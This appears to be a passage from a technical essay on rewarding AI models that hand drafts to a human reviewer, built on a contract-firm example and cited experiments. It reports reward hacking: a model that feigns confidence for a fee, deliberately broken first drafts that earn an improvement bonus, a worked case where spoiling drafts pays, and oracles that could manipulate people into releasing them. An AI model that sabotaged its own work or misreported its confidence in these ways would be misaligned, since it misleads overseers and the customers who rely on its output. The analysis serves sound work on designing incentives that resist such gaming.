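The contract firm's program would send a summary to the lawyer whenever reported confidence fell below h − c. Individual reports would matter here, unlike in the trivia experiment, because the program has to separate easy contracts from hard ones. The reports must also be accurate, and a stated incentive can distort them.

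In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told a language model its true chance of success on each task. Under the prompt's rules, the model earned a fee whenever a simulated user gave it the task instead of doing it themselves. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances, the same incentive raised its overconfidence from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points.

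This is hidden uncertainty, and it appeared without further training. By contrast, the model reported low confidence on only 1.7% of the tasks it would probably get right. That figure is weak evidence about whether it would feign uncertainty, because the fee gave it a reason to sound confident. A test for feigned uncertainty would pay the model when the user took over.

You et al. measured confidence with prompts that mentioned neither help nor its cost. A firm could do the same to keep a stated incentive from affecting the model's confidence reports, but this wouldn't undo a habit learned in training. If a model earned more reward in training by reporting low confidence, it might keep doing so even when the prompt doesn't mention help or its cost.

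### Rewarding useful questions

All of these experiments offer the model a complete answer from someone else. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* instead tests whether agents ask for information they need to do the work themselves. Researchers at Scale AI took 300 programming and database tasks and removed three to five essential details from each or made them unclear. For example, a database task might ask for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask questions of a simulated human, a language model that supplies a missing detail only when asked for it specifically.

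The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps it asks about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean,

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is low if either one is low. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores only 14.5%.

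Here models usually failed by asking too little. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the details, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although each task had about four missing details, and solved 5.3%. Some models evidently ask too often in a quiz while others of the same generation ask too seldom on work tasks, so a high rate of asking in one setting is a poor guide to how often models will ask in another.

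In real use, nobody marks where a task is missing information. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Asking more often on harder tasks is the right pattern, but Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may have been unnecessary.

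The HiL-Bench researchers also trained Qwen3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, with the reward for useful questions described earlier. They trained it on 120 tasks of one type, either database or programming, and tested it on 30 new ones. Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks, according to *HiL-Bench*, a post about the same work (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). Training on either type also improved the score on the other.

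The reward has a safeguard against never asking, which withholds the final reward from an agent that finds no gaps. As written, the safeguard has no effect, because the final reward equals the share of gaps found and would be zero anyway. The payments for useful questions discourage silence instead.

The reward in HiL-Bench has no term for completing the task, yet the trained model completed more tasks. The model can't create more rewarded questions by skipping work, because the list of gaps is fixed in advance and the missing details appear nowhere in its files. Under full credit for expert-corrected outputs, a model can skip an easy contract and still be rewarded for the summary the lawyer writes.

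Unlike a flat review fee, the reward also encourages the agent to do some work before asking for help. The agent can see many gaps only after exploring the database, and when the researchers took away Claude Opus 4.6's tools for exploring it, the model's recall fell from 61% to 11%.

The contract firm could reward a model for asking whether a side letter was signed, if the files don't show it, but not for asking the lawyer to read the letter. To do that, the firm would need to know which questions its files can't answer. In HiL-Bench, people planted the gaps, and each task then went through five or six rounds of human checking. If the firm instead rewarded every question that the lawyer answered helpfully, the model could again earn reward by passing on work it could have done.

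## Grading the draft instead of the correction

A flat review fee can send the right contracts to the lawyer, but it gives the model no incentive to work on a draft before handing it off. The simplest way to add that incentive is draft grading, which scores the model on its own draft whether or not the lawyer corrects it. This is a form of counterfactual crediting, which bases a model's reward on what would have happened without the correction.

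Draft grading gives the model the full benefit of its effort. Effort raises the model's average reward, after subtracting k, from 0.30 to 0.85 on the easy contract and from 0.10 to 0.35 on the hard one. The lawyer's skill doesn't affect the reward, so the model gains nothing by relying on it.

Unfortunately, the decision to hand off doesn't affect the reward either. A careful draft of the hard contract earns the model 0.35 with or without a review, although the firm gets 0.75 with a review and 0.35 without. The model also earns the same reward whatever confidence it reports, so training doesn't push its reports towards its real success rate, and they can drift at random.

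Any small side incentive can then determine whether the model asks for review. If the developer adds a review fee of just 0.01, a handoff earns p − 0.01 and the model does best by never asking. Handoffs are worthwhile only if the model receives some of the value the lawyer adds.

### Sharing the improvement

Blended credit pays the model its draft's grade plus a share β of the net improvement that the review brought. On average, a handoff earns

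p + β(h − c − p).

A draft that the model submits alone still earns p. The handoff therefore pays better when β(h − c − p) is positive. For any β above zero, this means

p < h − c,

which is exactly the organisation's rule. The size of β changes how much the model gains from a correct decision, but not which decision is correct.

Rearranging the reward shows what happens to effort:

(1 − β)p + β(h − c).

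If effort raises p by 0.3, it raises the reward for a handoff by 0.3(1 − β). At β = 0 the rule is draft grading, and at β = 1 it is a flat fee equal to the review cost, so effort before a handoff is not rewarded. When β is above 1, the draft's grade has a negative weight, so a worse draft gets a higher reward.

This rule comes from a short derivation, not a published experiment. It assumes that the developer knows c and has accurate grades for both the draft and the correction, and that the model has some idea of p and h. The value of h can vary between contracts because the reward uses the grade of each actual correction. On the patent licence, where h is 0.5 and p is 0.4, a handoff at β = 0.5 earns 0.35, so the model correctly keeps the draft. If the lawyer's time is limited, the developer can replace c with the full fee, c + μ.

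The table gives the model's reward in the running example for two values of β. The last row adds a draft that the model deliberately made wrong, which took no effort.

| What the model does | Easy, β = 0.5 | Hard, β = 0.5 | Easy, β = 1.5 | Hard, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works and submits | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Works and hands off | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Skips the work and submits | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
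| Skips the work and hands off | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Spoils the draft and hands off | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

At β = 0.5, the model works on both contracts, submits the easy one and hands off the hard one. No flat fee could produce that combination. The effort on the hard contract is worth its cost of 0.05 only if the firm values what the model learns from trying.

At β = 1.5, the model does best by spoiling every draft. A spoiled draft earns 1.20 after the lawyer repairs it, while a perfect draft that needs no review earns 1. On the easy contract, spoiling the draft beats honest work at any β above about 1.06.

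The developer can choose from a range of β values below 1. The model works on the hard contract before handing it off as long as β is below about 0.83. But a very small β makes the reward for a correct handoff too small to distinguish from training noise. Setting β to 0.625 leaves the widest gap between the best and second-best options on both contracts, about 0.06.

Blended credit can fail badly if a grader is stricter with drafts that go to the lawyer. Recall that m is the chance that a wrong, unreviewed output earns full reward anyway. If the lawyer's corrections expose every error in the drafts that the model flags, the model hands off only when

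β(h − c − p) > m(1 − p).

With β and m both at 0.5 and a perfect lawyer, no value of p satisfies this, so the model flags no contracts. It stops flagging even the hard contract once m passes one third, whereas under a flat fee of 0.2 it keeps flagging that contract until m passes 0.75. Under blended credit, a handoff exposes the draft's mistakes, and the model loses credit for them. A developer who uses blended credit therefore has more need to audit the outputs that skip review.

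### Refusing some reviews at random

The same average reward is possible without grading both versions of a summary. In withheld review, the firm refuses a random share w of the model's requests during training. After a refusal, the draft stands and earns its own grade. Otherwise the lawyer corrects it and the model earns the correction's grade less c. The average reward for a request is

wp + (1 − w)(h − c),

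which equals blended credit with β = 1 − w. Refusing half of all requests thus gives the same incentives as β = 0.5.

Withholding review also reduces the problem of uneven grading, as long as the same grader assesses drafts that were refused review and drafts that the model never flagged. With m at 0.5 and a perfect lawyer, the model then hands off drafts with p below 0.6, as it would under a flat fee.

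Withheld review makes the reward noisier. For a careful draft of the hard contract, blended credit gives 0.9 if the draft is right and 0.4 if it is wrong. Withheld review gives 0.8 after a correction, and 1 or 0 after a refusal. The average is 0.6 either way, before subtracting k, but the variance rises from 0.06 to 0.16. The firm would need about 2.7 times as many contracts to estimate that average as precisely.

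The model must not be able to predict a refusal. If the firm refuses requests only when the lawyer is on holiday in August, a model that can see the date can work hard that month and put in less effort the rest of the year. The firm should make the random choice to grant or refuse a request only after the model has finished its draft.

Refusals are harmless when nobody will rely on the draft, as with old contracts for which the firm already has correct summaries. On live work, they hurt the customers whose cases the model has flagged as doubtful. The firm loses 0.4 with each refusal on a careful draft of the hard contract, and a customer who acts on the wrong payment terms could lose much more.

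The firm can avoid this harm by having the lawyer correct every flagged draft and then choosing at random which version determines the reward. The customer always gets the corrected summary, and the firm has to grade the original draft in only a share w of cases. This takes more of the lawyer's time than real refusals do.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Withheld review has a precursor in a proposal for questioning very capable AI systems safely. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. An oracle rewarded for accurate predictions could phrase an answer so that people make it come true, or use its answers to manipulate people into releasing it.

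Their counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from people and sends it to an automatic grader. If R is the grade and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R′ = I × R.

The oracle receives no reward when anyone reads its answer, so it gains nothing from influencing them. It still has a reason to be accurate, because it must answer before the answer is either erased or shown to readers.

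A refused review, like an erasure, makes the quality of the unaided answer matter. But the contract firm can't copy the oracle's formula, because chance alone decides whether anyone reads the oracle's answer, while the drafting model can influence whether a lawyer sees its draft. If reviewed drafts earned nothing, requesting review would earn only wp, which is always less than the p the model gets by submitting its draft without review, so the model would never request one. The term (1 − w)(h − c) prevents this.

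Armstrong and O'Rourke also illustrated a side effect with a small experiment, in which they trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a prediction became public, the company's profit changed to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 and the public prediction was 6, the company made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if its predictions stayed hidden.

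Grading the draft similarly trains a model to write as if no lawyer will review its work. A good draft for a lawyer might mark the two clauses that need checking and leave a gap where a side letter is missing, while a draft meant for use without review might fill the gap with a plausible guess. If the grader scores only the final facts in the draft, the model scores higher on average by guessing, even though the guess makes the lawyer's job harder. Blended credit bases part of the reward on the corrected summary, so a draft can also be rewarded for helping the lawyer.

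Two of the proposal's restrictions also apply to withheld review. First, an automatic system has to be able to grade the hidden answer, which can require real work, such as trying a medical treatment to grade a prediction that it will succeed. Second, after an erasure, nobody may put the same question to another oracle, because the first oracle might then base its answer on how people will react to the second. At the contract firm, a customer might resubmit a contract after a refusal. If training credits the original draft with the summary that eventually comes back from the lawyer, the refusal no longer encourages effort.

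Later work removed the need to hide real answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) models the oracle using two linked copies of the world, with the reward coming only from the copy in which nobody reads the answer. It suggests that this approach could fix incentive problems in many other settings. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the imagined world the AI uses for planning. The contract firm could take a similar step by correcting every flagged draft and randomising only the reward.

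Oracles offer another way to encourage accurate confidence reports. Armstrong and O'Rourke reward predictions with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest average reward for reporting the true expected value. A common one subtracts the square of the gap between the report and the outcome. If a draft is right 90% of the time, reporting 90% loses 0.09 on average and reporting 30% loses 0.45. A developer could grade the draft, add this penalty for inaccurate reports, and have an outside program send the lawyer every draft with reported confidence below h − c.

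The model then earns nothing for the handoff itself, so it has no reason to feign or hide uncertainty. But the firm has to estimate h for each type of contract, whereas under blended credit the model does this. The penalty also reduces the reward for effort on hard contracts, because a draft with a 40% chance of being right is harder to predict than one with a 10% chance. With accurate reports, effort raises the average penalty from 0.09 to 0.24, which cancels half of the 0.30 it adds to the draft's grade. Giving the penalty a smaller weight would reduce this loss.

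### Difference rewards

Researchers who study teams of learning agents have long compared outcomes with and without one contributor. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines an agent's difference reward as the team's reward minus what the team would have earned without that agent.

Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, give the general theory. Let G be the score of the whole team and z the actions of all its members. Their Wonderful Life Utility for one agent is

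G(z) − G(z with the agent's action replaced by a fixed default).

The name fits a default that removes all of the agent's effects. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) compares that case to a world in which the agent never existed. A variant, the Aristocrat Utility, replaces the fixed default with an average over the actions the agent might have taken.

The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any action that raises the agent's own reward also raises the team's score. This reward also gives a clearer signal than giving every agent the team's score, G. Tumer and Wolpert tested this with 100 agents, each deciding whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set so that the errors would cancel out. Agents with the Aristocrat Utility did best, while agents that all received the team's score struggled to learn because each one's effect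 was lost among the others'.

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, brought the idea to neural networks with a method called COMA. They write the difference reward for agent a as

Dₐ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u₋ₐ, dₐ)),

where s is the situation, u is everyone's actions, u₋ₐ is the actions of everyone except a, and dₐ is a's default action. Computing this usually takes an extra simulation for each agent, and it is often unclear what the default should be. COMA instead trains a network, called a critic, to estimate Q, the total future reward from a set of actions. The critic then compares the agent's action with the average over its own policy:

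Aₐ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ π(u′ₐ | τₐ) Q(s, (u₋ₐ, u′ₐ)).

The sum runs over the actions u′ₐ open to the agent, and π is the probability that the agent chooses each one after its history τₐ. In small battles in the video game StarCraft, COMA performed significantly better on average than the other methods of its type that were tested.

A difference reward wouldn't restore a drafting model's incentive for effort, even if it stopped the model from taking credit for the lawyer's work. The team's score after a handoff is h − c. The difference reward subtracts what the lawyer would have achieved without a draft, which is the same however good the draft is. Subtracting it doesn't change which behaviour earns the most, so the model has the same incentives as under a fixed penalty of c.

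COMA gives the same result. Suppose the model works on half of the hard contracts before handing them off. After subtracting k, the team's score is 0.75 with the work and 0.80 without it, for an average of 0.775. Working has an advantage of −0.025 and skipping the work has an advantage of +0.025, so training discourages the work.

Draft grading leaves the lawyer's contribution out of the model's score. That contribution, the lawyer's difference reward, is the team's score minus what the draft would have been worth alone, or h − c − p. Draft grading subtracts all of it from the team's score, which leaves p, while blended credit subtracts a share 1 − β of it. Since p depends on the model's effort, this subtraction changes the model's incentives, as the developer intends.

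If a model received the lawyer's difference reward, it would earn credit only for how much the lawyer's correction improved its draft, so it would do best by writing the worst draft possible.

### Paying for improvement

In 2026, a contributor to an online forum conjectured that language models learn to make easily corrected mistakes in one message to earn reward for correcting them in the next. The contributor reported no experiment and conceded that developers usually reward only the latest message, in which case the earlier mistake earns nothing. The contributor suggested that the behaviour could still spread if developers trained models on conversations written by earlier versions. A habit of making and fixing small mistakes would fill those conversations with more mistakes to fix.

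The post's most concrete example is a student whose school graded drafts, proofreading and corrections separately. After losing marks because a first draft had too few errors, the student put typos into later essays on purpose.

Models have shown this behaviour in experiments where the reward for improvement is credited to the first draft. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to write code that reproduces a chart. The model writes a first version, receives feedback on it and writes a second. The researchers compared several rewards, including a bonus of 0.1 whenever the second version scored higher than the first.

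| Reward | First versions that ran | First score | Second score | Charts improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second version's score | 91.8% | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% |
| The same, plus the bonus | 64.5% | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% |
| The same, plus the bonus and half the first version's score | 96.5% | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% |

With the bonus alone, the model learned to write extremely poor first versions. The final charts scored slightly higher than before, so anyone who looked only at those would have seen progress. A slightly worse first version would also have earned the bonus, but the model may have written badly broken ones because they made improvement almost certain. The training method, GRPO, can also magnify a small bonus when the final scores are close.

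Adding half the first version's score to the reward stopped the sabotage, but it also led the model to repeat its first version unchanged 55.6% of the time. That would matter less at the contract firm, where the lawyer does the revising and isn't trained on the reward.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) restates a 1999 result about which bonuses are safe. A bonus can't change the best policy if it has the form

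γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ scores how promising a situation is, s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, and γ is the discount on future reward. With γ = 1 and the draft's grade as its score, the grade enters the total once as a gain, when the model writes the draft, and once as a loss, when the correction replaces it. The two cancel, so a bad draft earns nothing extra. A bonus for the repair alone includes the loss but not the gain.

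### How SCoRe protects the first attempt

A developer can give a large reward for improvement if none of it is credited to the first attempt. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind did this with a method called SCoRe, described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model attempts a problem, is told to fix any errors, and tries again without being told whether its first attempt was right.

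SCoRe was designed to address the opposite of sabotage, because ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write the best first attempt it could and then barely change it. SCoRe starts by training only the second attempt, while a strong penalty keeps the first close to what the original model would have written. It then trains both attempts and gives the second a bonus of ten times the change in correctness. The last column below shows what the first attempt would earn if it also received credit for what followed.

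| First attempt, then second | Reward for the second attempt | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 11 | 11 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | −10 | −9 |

Under the combined reward, a deliberate mistake followed by a correction would earn more than five times as much as two correct answers. SCoRe avoids this by giving each attempt only its own immediate reward. The first attempt earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, whatever happens next.

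On a standard set of math problems, the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 52.6% to 60.0% on the first attempt and from 41.4% to 64.4% on the second. In a programming test with a different model, second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%, while first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a drop too small to suggest sabotage.

Kumar and colleagues also tried giving the first attempt 80% of the later reward, with a bonus multiplier of 1. The model again stopped revising its answers, and they report no deliberate mistakes. This doesn't show that sharing the reward is safe, because those settings give the model no reason to make mistakes on purpose. The first attempt earns 1.8 for two right answers and 1.6 for a repaired mistake. With the usual multiplier of 10, a repaired mistake would earn it 8.8, while two right answers would still earn 1.8.

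### Later work on self-correction

Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, found that SCoRe's penalty on first attempts made training collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Before training, that model barely changed its answer in 93% of the cases where its second attempt was wrong, so the penalty, which holds the first attempt in place, also kept the second from changing.

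They replaced the penalty with a single reward for both attempts,

(r₂ − r₁) + γr₁,

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests that the first and second programs pass. Here γ sets how much the first attempt counts. At γ = 0, the model earns reward only for improvement, and training often lowered r₁ to get it. At γ = 1, only the second attempt matters, and the model didn't learn to correct itself. They settled on 0.5.

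Dividing this reward by γ turns it into blended credit with β = 1/γ and no penalty for review. Their preferred setting, γ = 0.5, corresponds to β = 2, where spoiling the draft should increase the model's reward. Yet after training, the model's first attempts passed all the tests on 45.0% of problems, up from 9.0%, and its second attempts passed on 54.2%.

This is probably because the same model writes both attempts. If it mostly copies its first program, a higher r₁ brings a higher r₂, and when both rise by 0.1, the reward still rises by 0.05. A lawyer who is always right removes this protection, because the corrected summary is equally good however good the draft was. The contract firm would take a much bigger risk with β = 2 than Cho and colleagues did.

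They also tried γ = 2, which corresponds to β = 0.5, and found training unstable. They suggest the model got no clear signal about which attempt had earned the reward. The maximum reward was also twice as large as at γ = 0.5, which could have contributed. In *MM-ReCoder*, the reward that included half the first version's score worked without this instability. That reward corresponds to β = 2/3, ignoring the small bonus. So the evidence on β below 1 is mixed, and all of it comes from models correcting themselves.

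Other self-correction methods also reward fixing a wrong answer more than keeping a right one. *SRPO* (2025) gives 0.5 for fixing a wrong first answer and 0.25 for keeping a right one. It also rewards a correct first answer directly, so a deliberate mistake lowers the total reward if that direct reward is more than 0.25. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets separate reward values for fixing an error, failing to fix it, revising a right answer needlessly and spoiling a right answer. A model can earn the reward for fixing an error only if its first answer was wrong. Developers can cap the reward a model gets for fixing its own error, or they can avoid applying that reward to the first answer, as SCoRe does.

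*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) takes the second approach. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. If the retry succeeds, only the words of the reflection receive credit. *PAG* (2025) also trains each turn separately, and the model revises an answer only when it has judged that answer to be wrong. The paper reports that when the model had to revise every time, it soon stopped changing its answers.

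### Separate credit for the draft and the handoff

The contract firm could divide credit in the same way. It would reward the words of the draft with the draft's grade, and the words of the confidence report with the value of what followed, which is h − c after a handoff and p otherwise. On the hard contract, effort would add the full 0.3 to the draft's reward, and a correct handoff would add 0.4 to the report's reward. With a single blended reward at β = 0.5, each gain is half as large.

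This works only if the model finishes the draft before it reports its confidence. The separation is also incomplete, because both updates change the same network and any reasoning before the draft might affect both parts. Kim, Li and Lee's training method for requests partly applies the same idea by giving the text before a request only a little credit for the final answer.

A training technique in *MM-ReCoder* could get more training out of each correction the lawyer makes. For part of the training, the model writes one first version of each chart and then several second versions, and it is updated only on the second versions. The contract model could write one draft and then eight confidence reports on it. A single correction from the lawyer, plus a grade for the draft, would be enough to reward all eight. The reports could also be compared more fairly because they would all concern the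 same draft.

### Where the draft's grade comes from

All of these rules need a grade for drafts that the lawyer has replaced. In some fields, a draft can be graded against what later happens. In the setting that Montreuil and colleagues study, the true outcome becomes known every round, even when the system has used an expert's prediction. When a weather model defers to a forecaster, the model's own forecast can still be checked against the next day's weather.

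A corrected contract summary gives no such feedback. If the draft omitted the supplier's right to suspend services and the lawyer added it, the omission never harms the customer and no later event reveals it, so the firm has to judge the draft by reading it.

Lawyers normally fix a draft without grading it. The obvious substitute is to compare the draft with the corrected text, but this can mark a correct draft as wrong because lawyers also rewrite sentences that are already right. Suppose this happens to a fifth of correct drafts, while drafts that skip review get accurate grades. At β = 0.5, the threshold for a handoff falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. The model then stops reporting doubts about drafts that are between 67% and 80% likely to be right, because a correct draft can lose credit if a lawyer rewords it.

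Anchoring causes the opposite error. A lawyer who starts from the draft may leave some of its mistakes in place, just as people in the letter-search experiment accepted boxes around the wrong letter. The draft then matches the correction and is marked right. If the lawyer overlooks 30% of wrong drafts, a careful draft of the hard contract appears to be right 58% of the time instead of 40%. At β = 0.5, a handoff earns 0.69 before subtracting k, although its real value under the rule is 0.51. This inflated reward encourages needless handoffs. The reward for effort also shrinks, because missed mistakes raise the scores of careless drafts more than those of careful ones.

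These errors won't reliably cancel out, since lawyers differ in how much they rewrite and how much they miss. It would be better to have a second lawyer grade the draft against the contract without seeing the correction. The firm needs this only for a random sample of flagged drafts. At *GDPval*'s average of $86 per assessment, grading one flagged draft in ten would add an average of $8.60 to the cost of each review. That is cheap, but the reward for effort would then come from only a tenth of the flagged drafts. Each sampled grade would have to count ten times as much to keep the average reward the same, which would make training noisier. The second lawyer should also grade some drafts that the model didn't flag, so that flagged drafts aren't held to a stricter standard.

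## Corrections that arrive part-way through a task

So far, the lawyer has corrected finished drafts. On a longer job, the lawyer may step in halfway, fix one mistake and hand the job back to the model. A single reward at the end then covers the model's mistake, the lawyer's fix and everything the model did afterwards.

Suppose the model works through a hard contract in eight steps and has to choose between two versions of a side letter, one of them out of date.

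| Steps | Who acts | What happens | Credit if every step gets the final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Model | Finds the main agreement | 1 |
| 3–4 | Model | Relies on the out-of-date letter | 1 |
| 5–6 | Lawyer | Takes over and finds the current letter | 1 |
| 7–8 | Model | Writes a correct summary | 1 |

Equal credit reinforces the choice of the wrong letter as strongly as it reinforces the correct summary. It can even give the wrong letter a higher average reward. Suppose the model picks the wrong letter half the time, and the lawyer always notices and takes over, so that the final summary is right 90% of the time. When the model picks the right letter, it finishes alone and is right only 70% of the time, because nobody catches its subtler mistakes. The average reward is 0.9 for the wrong letter and 0.7 for the right one, so training favours the wrong one.

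This again gives full credit, with h at 0.9 and p at 0.7. But the model gets help by making a visible mistake instead of asking, much as the HACO car did by driving toward the road boundary.

### How a rescue inflates earlier steps

As with HACO, a robot that learns from a critic's value estimates can credit a mistake with the rescue that followed. The target for each estimate is the reward at that step plus the discounted value of the next step. With a discount of 0.99 per step, if a rescue leads to success 20 steps after a mistake, the mistake gets a value of about 0.82. If the robot had been 10 steps from success when it made the mistake, a good action would have had a value of 0.90. The delay therefore lowers the mistake's value a little, but without the rescue that value would have been zero.

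*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, which calls its system HIL-SERL, warns operators against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success, because these lead the critic to overestimate values, especially early in training, and can make training unstable. It recommends making specific corrections and letting the robot explore on its own the rest of the time.

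HIL-SERL has no special credit rule for the steps before a takeover, yet its robots achieved near-perfect success on almost all their tasks. One likely reason is that the operators intervened less as the robots improved, so mistakes later in training were more likely to end in failure.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, tried to remove the undeserved credit. Their method, PACT, estimates the robot's progress with a small network trained on 20 demonstrations per task, and marks the stretch before a takeover where this estimate drops. It then compares the critic's values for the robot's proposed action and the human's action at the moment of takeover. If the robot's action has the higher value, PACT subtracts the difference from the value targets for the marked stretch, with the largest deductions near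 its end.

On five real-robot tasks, PACT averaged 82.5% success, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, and the share of training steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. PACT also trains the robot directly to move towards the human's action and away from its own, so this comparison doesn't show how much the change in credit contributed.

PACT's deduction can also miss inflated values. If the critic gives the robot's action 0.8 and the human's 0.9, it has ranked them correctly and PACT subtracts nothing, even if a rescue has inflated both numbers. *ReF-HIL* (2026) points out that the critic can also rank human actions correctly but still undervalue them. The method therefore learns a separate reference value from successful human experience.

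### Rewarding only the steps after the last takeover

A simpler remedy is to ignore the final outcome for every step before the model last regained control. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called HABC that does this when training robots controlled by large vision-and-language models. In the timeline above, only steps 7 and 8 would receive the outcome label. The lawyer's steps would serve as examples to copy, and steps 1 to 4 would get no label.

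HABC doesn't need to punish the mistake because it learns by weighted imitation. It trains the robot to repeat its own successful steps, with more weight on those that raised the estimated chance of success or brought the end closer. A mistake that the robot is never trained to repeat should become rarer. The drawback is that the sound work in steps 1 and 2 earns no credit either.

The researchers tested HABC on three tasks for a two-armed robot, with 50 trials of each.

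| Training | Pencil pouch | Paper bag | Snack bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 36% | 44% | 12% |
| HABC, first phase | 60% | 78% | 22% |
| HABC, best later version | 92% | 88% | 38% |

In the first phase, the snack bag task had 11 successes instead of 6, a difference that could be chance. The bottom row reports the best version from several more rounds of training, so it probably overstates how well the method works a little, but the gains are too large for that to explain them.

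These results don't isolate the effect of the credit rule, because the closest comparison method not only lacked the rule but also used a different critic and either kept or dropped each step instead of weighting it. But copying the human's corrections can't explain the gains by itself. When Fang, Huang and colleagues trained a robot on equal parts demonstrations and corrections, it did worse on two of the three tasks than one trained on demonstrations alone.

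Their data collection may also have helped. Operators rescued about half of the failing runs and let the rest fail. The unrescued runs show the critic where mistakes lead without help, much as withholding review does for drafts. A firm whose lawyer rescued every failing job would have far fewer labelled failures to learn from.

### Charging the step where the takeover began

Other methods, like HACO, add a penalty only at the first step of a takeover. In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) deduct 10 points, the same as for a crash. They don't penalize the later steps, because the human is driving by then and those situations don't indicate bad driving by the agent.

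In the contract timeline, the penalty would be applied at step 5, although the model chose the wrong letter at step 3. A critic that predicts later penalties shifts part of the penalty back to step 3, but also to steps 1 and 2, which were fine. To distinguish those steps from the mistake, it needs data from other runs in which the same early steps led to no takeover. The more the delay before a takeover varies, the more runs it needs.

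Human takeovers can come very late. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for a total of 24 training runs. The researchers judged the robot's actions using value estimates from a well-trained policy. The robot's actions were about as close to the best available action when people took over as at other times. Takeovers tended to follow a recent lack of progress, when the estimated value had levelled off or fallen.

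A rule based on stalled progress predicted 61% of the takeovers in held-out data, while a rule based on bad actions predicted 45%. But only 17.5% of the moments the progress rule flagged were takeovers, so it still leaves much of people's timing unexplained.

A late penalty can punish a good action, as HACO's flat penalty may have done. For example, the contract model might search the wrong folder for 15 steps, then open the right one just as the lawyer loses patience and takes over.

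Teegavarapu and colleagues also had four people supervise six training methods on two simulated tasks. A method that gives negative reward just before each takeover failed to learn in the time available. HIL-SERL's approach, which has no such penalty, also failed, so this result doesn't show that the penalty caused the failure.

Their data also cast doubt on the assumption that the person taking over knows best. By the reference estimates, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. The participants were steering a simulated arm with a simplified controller, so a lawyer correcting a contract should do better. Still, PACT assumes the human's action is always better, and HABC copies human actions as demonstrations.

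Q-OIL instead treats a correction as a hint about where to explore, and adds a reward bonus for each step the human takes. With a single critic, credit from this bonus spread back to the mistakes before the takeover, and success fell as the bonus grew. The researchers therefore added a second critic that learns only from the task reward, and used it to estimate the value of later steps. This kept the bonus from reaching earlier steps, and success stayed stable when they varied the size of the bonus fifty-fold.

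This is unusually direct evidence that passing credit for a rescue back to earlier actions does harm, although the human who took over in that test was simulated. Separating the critics stops only the bonus from being passed back. The ordinary reward for a rescued success can still raise the value of the mistakes made before the rescue.

### When the model repairs its own error

All the robot methods above learn from a person who takes over. In *Of Errors and Echoes*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) study a similar problem without an expert. They train language-model agents that use software tools and sometimes repair their own errors. Their method, ECHO, uses a separate language model to judge which steps caused an error.

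In their example, a customer wants item A and insists on paying by gift card.

| Step | What the agent does | Judge's label | Effect on credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects item B | New error | Shares the penalty for the wrong item |
| 2 | Checks the stock of B | Inherited consequence | None |
| 3 | Keeps using B after the mismatch is visible | Missed correction | Shares the penalty for the wrong item |
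| 4 | Switches to item A | Successful correction | Earns limited repair credit |
| 5 | Pays by credit card | New error | Separate penalty |

The judge reads the whole run to find possible errors, but decides whether a step was at fault using only what the agent could see at the time. It therefore does not blame step 2. All five steps still share the reward for the final result.

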